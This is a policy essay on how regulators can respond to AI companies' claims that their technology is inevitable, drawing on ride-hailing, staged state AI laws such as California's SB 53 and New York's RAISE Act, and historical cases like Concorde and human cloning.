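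The same story can illustrate a company making itself too big to ban. Kang's best evidence for his own reading is that the tactic failed when people disliked the product. The scooter-rental companies Bird and Lime put their scooters on city pavements without permission, as Uber had put drivers on the road. When Santa Monica considered restrictions, they shut down service there and urged users to lobby the city. But many people resented having scooters in their way, and local officials could limit the companies with little backlash. New Yorkers turned against Airbnb after seeing landlords take flats off the rental market, and the city began to enforce its limits strictly.

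Kang doesn't think the companies were acting for the public good, and he says his argument applies only when elected officials make the decision. The argument also depends on people being able to judge a product by living with it. Parents and teachers can see some of what chatbots do to children's homework, but nobody can tell from using a model whether it would help a stranger make a biological weapon. A city can't find out by allowing the model for a year, as it can with scooters. Even with ride-hailing, some of the feedback came late, since New York's taxi drivers were deep in debt before most people noticed. Kang gives a good reason to leave room for experiments with everyday uses of AI, but little reason to delay checks on the most capable models.

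### Four responses to a new business

Officials can do more than allow or ban a new business. In 2017, Biber and colleagues distinguished four responses and applied each to Uber. Governments have since adopted or proposed similar responses to AI.

| Response | Applied to Uber | A similar response to AI |
|---|---|---|
| "Block": keep the newcomer out | Only licensed taxis may carry passengers | Italy's order against DeepSeek's chatbot in 2025 |
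| "Free Pass": let it in without applying the old rules | Taxi rules continue to bind only taxis | The ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws, which the Senate rejected |
| "OldReg": let it in under the old rules | Uber meets the safety rules for taxis | Applying disability law to hiring software |
| "NewReg": write new rules | The city abolishes medallions and writes new safety and privacy rules | California's SB 53 |

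They recommend three steps for choosing a response. A regulator should first ask whether the current rules favour the old kind of business or the new one, because the law should neither penalise nor subsidise a company for how it organises its work. By this standard, both a block and a free pass need special justification, so the regulator next asks whether safety, privacy or another public interest provides it. Finally, the regulator considers whether people who relied on the old rules, such as taxi owners who had bought medallions, deserve compensation.

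An employer might replace its recruiters with software. If the law punishes a recruiter for rejecting disabled applicants but doesn't cover a program that does the same, it favours the software, which is a reason to apply the old rule to both. Officials may then find that applicants can't prove discrimination because they never see how the program scored them. That would justify a new duty to keep records. Neither decision requires officials to judge whether AI in general is good or bad.

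The method is less helpful for the most capable models because it compares a new business with an established one that does the same job, and no licensed trade existed for building systems that can find thousands of software flaws. Regulators therefore have to start from the second step, the danger to the public.

The third step also has a timing problem. Biber and colleagues discuss compensation mainly for established businesses, but the longer a free pass lasts, the more the newcomer's investors and customers can say that they relied on it too. If a government had promised AI companies ten years without state rules, it would have found it much harder to impose strict rules afterwards.

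### Laws that start small

Legislators can pass a modest law early and decide in advance how it will become stricter or end, so they don't have to choose between a complete code now and nothing until later.

The easiest first step is to make companies report what they know. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 and legislators amended the following spring, requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours. It takes effect in January 2027. In Collingridge's dilemma, early regulation is difficult because officials don't yet know enough about a technology. Reports give them some of that knowledge and hardly slow a company down.

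The main objection to disclosure is that companies report only the incidents they look for and recognise. Illinois has responded with a law that will require developers to hire independent auditors, and Ramzanali and Lenhart note that California will soon designate and oversee organisations that do similar work. A second is that disclosure may become a substitute for stronger rules. American websites have published privacy policies since the 1990s, and Congress still hasn't enacted stronger rules on privacy.

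Legislators can use thresholds to increase a company's duties automatically as it grows. California's SB 53 applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. All of them must publish basic information about new models and report serious incidents, but only those with annual revenue above $500 million must also write, publish and follow a detailed safety framework. A start-up that grows past both thresholds takes on the heavier duties without a new vote. Legislators therefore set those duties while the company is small, before it has many users to mobilise.

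Critics reply that computing power is a poor measure of danger, because developers keep finding ways to build equally capable models with less of it. If the computing needed for a given ability fell by two-thirds each year, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need only about 10²⁵ in two years, and the law would no longer cover it. SB 53 therefore requires California's technology department to recommend updated definitions every year from 2027. The legislature still has to vote to adopt them, though the threshold was supposed to make such votes unnecessary. A threshold based on what a model can do in tests would stay useful for longer, but developers and regulators would have to agree on the tests.

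Expiry dates deal with the opposite risk, that a bad early rule survives for decades. Utah's Artificial Intelligence Policy Act took effect in May 2024 and was due to lapse a year later. Among other things, it required licensed professionals to tell clients when they were dealing with generative AI. Because of the deadline, legislators had to decide in 2025 whether to keep the Act, and they had a year's experience to draw on. They extended it to July 2027 and limited the disclosure duty to high-risk conversations, such as those about health or money.

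In a divided legislature, however, an expiry date favours opponents of a rule, because they need only block a vote to renew it. This would make expiry dates risky in Congress. Legislators can reverse the advantage by putting the date on an exemption instead. Under a law that Texas adopted in 2025, approved companies may test AI systems without some of the usual licences for up to 36 months. If nobody acts, the exemption ends and the company must follow the rules that protect the public.

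These laws take time to write, and in the meantime officials can enforce the ones they have. Nelson's *Disrupting the Disruption Narrative* (2025) treats ride-hailing as a warning to AI regulators, because Uber and Lyft deliberately operated outside the taxi rules and argued that their services were too new for those rules. She thinks the AI industry now makes the same argument about its products. She recommends applying current law first, adding new law where it falls short and then revising both regularly. Dickinson would agree with the first step, though he thinks it is usually enough. A 2025 California law, AB 316, makes current law easier to apply by preventing anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a lawsuit by arguing that the system acted autonomously.

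Relying on old law also adds to regulatory debt. Export controls gave the Commerce Department a quick way to restrain Anthropic in June 2026, but Congress didn't design them to test product safety. Ramzanali and Lenhart cite two legal scholars, Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, who consider this sort of presidential regulation less transparent, accountable and stable than a statute. Enforcement can also end with an election. In 2022 the federal agency that handles job discrimination explained how disability law applied to hiring software. It removed the guidance from its website in January 2025, a week after Trump took office, even though the law hadn't changed.

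Starting with limited rules works only if a government can still strengthen them later. A federal law that required reports from AI companies and permanently overrode stricter state laws would trade that ability for information. Congress could avoid this by setting an expiry date for the override. If it hadn't agreed on stronger rules by then, the states would get their powers back, and that prospect would give the companies a reason to want Congress to pass those rules in time.

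## How a regulator can tell a tactic from a forecast

Companies may resist even a modest early rule by saying that nobody can stop their product. An official can rarely tell whether the speaker believes this, and sincere people make bad forecasts too. The official can more easily judge whether the claim, if true, would be a reason to delay the rule. Five questions help an official judge this, as long as the answers can be checked against the company's records.

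### What exactly is inevitable?

Someone who calls a technology inevitable may mean that it will exist, that people will adopt it, that one company's way of supplying it will prevail, or that any rule against it will fail. Andy Grove of the chip maker Intel made a very broad claim in 1998, when he said that "whatever can be done, will be done" and that stopping technological change was not an option. Karpf argues in *The myth of technological inevitability* that such statements replace the question of whether something should happen with the question of when it will.

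When a company says a technology is inevitable, a regulator can ask for a date, a measurable outcome and the rule that the company expects to fail. "AI will transform medicine" might then become "most hospitals will use AI to read scans by 2030, even if you make us test it first". The new version could prove false, and it gives no reason to drop the tests. Some officials already separate the claim that change is coming from claims about its effects. According to Parallel Parliament (2026), a website that republishes British debates, the minister Lord Leong told the House of Lords that change was inevitable but its consequences were not.

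The most useful records are the company's internal forecasts, especially any that estimate growth with and without the proposed rule. If they predict slower growth with the rule, the company's planners don't think the rule is futile. A vague answer from a company witness is weaker evidence of a tactic, because witnesses speak loosely under questioning. The regulator should ask for the claim again in writing before treating a vague answer as evasion.

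### Would it still happen if the speaker stopped?

Obsolete's *Human level AI is not inevitable* describes a common argument inside AI companies that if they don't build human-level AI, someone else will, and less responsibly. If that is right, restricting one company achieves little, but a rule for all of them may still work. After Uber and Lyft left Austin in 2016, smaller services such as RideAustin and Fasten carried passengers there under the city's fingerprint rule, which the city kept for another year.

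A regulator should ask for the company's estimates of its lead over rivals, and for a record of what competitors did when the company delayed a product or left a market. Comparing estimates written for different readers also helps, because a company has reason to tell investors that it is far ahead and regulators that its rivals are close behind.

Companies' answers can mislead when several companies could replace one another. Each can truthfully say that the others would carry on, even if a rule binding all of them would stop the product. So the regulator should also ask what would happen if every company had to stop at once.

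### Would a modest rule destroy it?

If governments can't stop a technology, an audit shouldn't stop it either. Someone who says an audit would ruin it may mean that one company or country would fall behind. That can be a serious argument, but it is about the harm a particular rule would do, which officials can try to estimate.

Companies that sell shares to the public in the United States must tell investors about important risks, which often include regulation. In its 2019 prospectus, Uber warned that having to treat its drivers as employees would force it to change its business fundamentally. Because lawyers tend to list every danger they can think of, a regulator should also look for actual sums of money and for what the company did under similar rules elsewhere. The effect of a rule may also differ between a large company and a small one.

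Some companies say that rules would help them. Microsoft's Ginny Badanes told the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights in February 2026 that strong regulatory frameworks would increase public trust in AI, and that people won't use technology they don't trust (*Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence*, 2026). But it is easy to welcome regulation in general. When a committee member asked at the same hearing who should be responsible if a model gives bad legal advice or manipulates someone, Rob Sherman of Meta said he wouldn't feel comfortable giving a view on the right legal framework.

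### What will the company gain by waiting?

A claim of inevitability matters most when the company making it also asks for time, as Uber did in its 2017 letter to the Polish government. A user base that grows 10% a month roughly triples in a year. The regulator should ask for monthly user numbers, the growth the company expects during the delay, and any large contracts or building projects it plans to finish before the delay ends.

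People also ask for time without claiming that anything is inevitable. Thierer (2025), in *How a Learning Period Moratorium Can Address Premature Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, asked Congress to consider a temporary limit on new federal, state and local AI rules. Thierer works for the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited government. He wanted to give developers, especially small ones, "breathing space", and pointed out that American legislators had introduced more than 900 AI bills in the first three months of 2025. He thought those bills could do real damage, so he was not arguing that regulation is futile. Still, officials will learn little during such a pause unless companies have to report what happens.

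Companies sometimes need more time to comply with a rule. Europe's technical standards for AI were late, for example, and a small firm may need months to hire people who understand the law. A regulator can test a request for delay by offering a later date in return for reports in the meantime. A company that needs the time has good reason to accept, but one that hopes the rule will disappear will probably object to any date.

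### Has any country already restrained it?

If a rule works in one country, the claim that no such rule can work is false, though the rule may still be difficult to apply elsewhere. In *The AI distraction machine*, Mulgan (2026) points out that China has some of the world's toughest laws on disclosing software vulnerabilities and still produced DeepSeek's unusually cheap models. He thinks this weakens the argument that a country must choose between regulation and advanced technology.

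A regulator can check a company's claims against its licence applications, product changes and letters to regulators in other countries. A company that has already built a feature to satisfy one government can't easily tell another that the feature is impossible. But a foreign law may look effective only because nobody enforces it, or may depend on powers that a democracy wouldn't want. A lack of examples can also mislead, since it may only mean that no government has tried.

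### Two examples from 2025

In March 2025, OpenAI (2025) answered the White House's request for advice on its AI Action Plan with both a forecast and a list of requests. It said that computers used to take twenty years to beat people at a new test but now took one or two, and that it saw "no reason why those advancements will stop in the near future". It also asked for relief from the 781 AI bills that state legislators had proposed that year. Under its proposal, companies that joined a voluntary federal scheme would receive protection from liability, including from state rules on the security of the most advanced models.

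OpenAI forecast what AI would be able to do, and progress since then has matched the forecast. But the forecast was not a reason to drop a state law on safety testing, because the law would still apply to a more capable model. OpenAI had a stronger argument that AI would advance without the company, because DeepSeek had just shown that Chinese developers were close behind.

OpenAI did worst on the question of whether modest rules would be ruinous. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Asks White House to Shield AI From State Rules* (2025) quotes its warning that if Chinese developers could use any data while American companies lost their "fair use" right to train on copyrighted work, "the race for AI is effectively over". That warning is consistent with saying that AI will keep advancing, because it could do so even if America lost the race. But an official would need figures on what licensing the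 work would cost before accepting that a copyright rule could decide who wins.

OpenAI also had much to gain from a delay. ChatGPT had more than 400 million users at the time and about twice as many by October. In China, DeepSeek had nearly caught up despite the country's rules for chatbots. OpenAI reasonably pointed out that American states could enforce their laws more easily against American companies than Chinese ones. But it also wanted governments to coordinate bans on chips from the Chinese company Huawei, so it evidently thought some restrictions on AI would work.

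Nine months later Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, made a claim of inevitability that does much better. He told the Joint Committee on Human Rights, at a hearing for *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2025), that disruption to work, education and society was "baked in already". He said it would happen over about ten years even if regulators stopped all development, because companies were adopting AI very quickly but not yet using it in much depth. His claim answers the first two questions because it is limited to adoption and holds even if every developer stops.

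Asked whether large technology companies could regulate themselves, Mollick said no. He mainly recommended a fast-moving public body that would closely follow the newest models and respond as harms appeared. He warned that trying to anticipate every harm could make things worse, but he didn't say that rules would destroy AI. His approach involves some waiting, though the government would have to start building the body immediately. He admitted that he didn't know enough about regulation to name a country that had done it well.

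He isn't a neutral observer, since he wrote a bestselling book about working with AI and talks regularly to people at the companies. But he gave the committee a reason to doubt experts. In 2022 the best forecasters put the chance of an AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 2.3%, but two companies' models did it.

### False alarms and missed tactics

The other witness at that hearing, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, gave a 90% chance that AI would match human ability at any online job between 2027 and 2030. He wanted Britain to ban the development of uncontrolled superintelligence, but conceded that restrictions would "at best" delay the problem. He had no product to protect and was asking for the strictest rule of all, yet an official who treated every confident forecast as a lobbying tactic would have dismissed him.

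*The Stories We Govern By* compares one manifesto from each of three groups: people who fear that AI will cause human extinction, people who want to accelerate it, and scholars concerned with its present harms. It finds that the first two groups both present AI's course as largely fixed but make opposite demands. The comparison uses only one text per group, and it probably overstates the fatalism of the first group, who call for an "off switch" in their manifesto. The paper also cites research on official documents from China, the United States, France and Germany, whose governments all described AI as inevitable but chose different policies. A regulator can therefore infer little about what speakers want from the fact that they call AI inevitable.

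A forecast that a technology is coming can even be a reason to prepare for it. Parallel Parliament (2026) records a June debate in which a member of the House of Lords, who believed that the AI revolution was already on its way, proposed that a committee of both houses examine an AI bill before it was introduced.

Some claims of inevitability are true, such as the claim that nobody can recall a published model, and others may become true later. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) identifies several ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. Powerful chips could spread widely, developers could come to need fewer of them, or someone could release a catastrophically dangerous model. Barnett thinks officials may not recognise the point of no return when they reach it. On this view, delay is harmful because a company's claim that "it is too late" may be false today but true in three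 years.

The five questions can also miss stalling by companies that never call anything inevitable. Mulgan describes a "feint", in which executives call for regulation in public while their lobbyists oppose it in private. An official would need lobbying records and the company's comments on actual bills to detect this. Mulgan also counts companies' frequent warnings about human extinction as a distraction from present-day rules. He may be right about some executives' motives, but those motives wouldn't make the danger less real.

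### Technologies that people expected and didn't get

In the 1960s many people in aviation expected supersonic airliners to take over long-distance travel. Boeing designed the 747 so that it could carry freight once they did. But Congress stopped funding an American supersonic airliner in 1971, and two years later the aviation regulator banned civil supersonic flight over land because of the noise. Only Air France and British Airways bought Concorde, the Anglo-French model, and they retired it in 2003.

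Regulation kept Concorde off many routes, but the plane also burned a great deal of fuel to carry about a hundred people. AI has far more customers, and private investors pay for most of it, so Congress couldn't stop it by withholding a grant. Still, the case shows that a government can restrict a prestigious technology for decades. It can also reverse the restriction, as President Trump did in June 2025 when he ordered the Federal Aviation Administration to lift the ban on supersonic flight over land.

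Predictions about human cloning sounded more like today's predictions about AI. After scientists in Edinburgh cloned Dolly the sheep in 1996, the physicist Richard Seed announced that he would clone a person and that "if I don't do it, someone else will". In 2001 the head of a biotechnology company told *Wired* that human cloning was "too bloody easy" and had probably already happened, but as far as anyone knows, no one has cloned a person yet.

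Karpf explains why no rogue laboratory cloned a human. Dolly the sheep took 277 attempts, President Clinton had barred federal funding for human cloning, and a research team would have had to deceive its university's ethics board and risk every member's career. Morrison (2025) adds that illnesses in cloned animals discouraged the work. So the argument that someone else will do it can fail even without a worldwide ban. But cloning differs from AI in two ways. Few people wanted a cloned child, whereas AI companies have eager customers, and no country feared that a rival would gain a military advantage from cloning, whereas AI companies' governments worry about China.

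Matthijs Maas's survey of restrained technologies, *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), includes cases with military value. By its count, countries considered or began between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union also gave up radiological weapons. Maas thinks people underestimate how common restraint is because they mostly remember the weapons that countries built. But he also explains that restraint was easier when a project took many years, made no money along the way and belonged to a single institution, and none of these conditions describes AI well.

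AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* argues that preventing an invention is much easier than stopping an existing one from spreading. If so, cloning is a better guide to AI systems that nobody has built yet than to the chatbots people already use.

For those, genetic engineering may be the closest parallel. The Guardian describes how biologists in the 1970s halted some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, then resumed them under safety rules. The technology later spread widely, along with the rules. But most of the scientists depended on public grants, so governments had more influence over them than they have over a company with billions of its own.

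### Making delay harder

Even a regulator who asks good questions can lose years to unfinished consultations. Deadlines help if missing them has a consequence. In 1984 Congress told the Environmental Protection Agency to set standards for treating hazardous waste by fixed dates. If the agency was late, companies could no longer bury the untreated waste, so they had a reason to want the standards on time. By contrast, the US Food and Drug Administration must answer public petitions within 180 days, but it can meet that deadline with a provisional reply. An AI law could follow the waste law by setting a strict default rule that takes effect unless the regulator adopts a better one by the deadline.

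But a strict default can be a bad rule, and an agency may rush its decision to avoid it. Officials can reduce this risk by imposing interim duties that will be useful whatever they decide later, such as making companies report monthly user numbers and serious incidents, and keep the results of safety tests. Barnett recommends measures of this general kind, which cost relatively little now and preserve the power to restrain AI later. Officials can then add stricter duties in stages. Nelson suggests learning from the US standards institute NIST, which numbered its voluntary AI guidance "1.0", as a software company would, so that everyone expects a revision.

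Officials who decide to wait should publish their reasons, along with who asked for the delay, what evidence would end it and when they will decide again. If they are waiting because they think a rule can't work, they should name the rule and explain why it would fail. Publishing these details makes vague appeals to the future harder to use and lets later officials check whether the prediction came true.

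American agencies already have to explain why they refuse a petition, and courts can review their reasons. In 1999 campaigners asked the Environmental Protection Agency to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars. The agency refused in 2003, partly because it thought that acting alone might weaken America's position in climate negotiations. In 2007 the Supreme Court ruled that such reasons were not enough, because the law required the agency to consider whether the gases endangered people. The agency concluded in 2009 that they did. The campaigners could challenge the refusal because the agency had published its reasons, but they still waited ten years for that conclusion, so a duty to give reasons also needs a deadline. Congress is harder to hold to either requirement, because no court can make its leaders explain why a bill never came to a vote.
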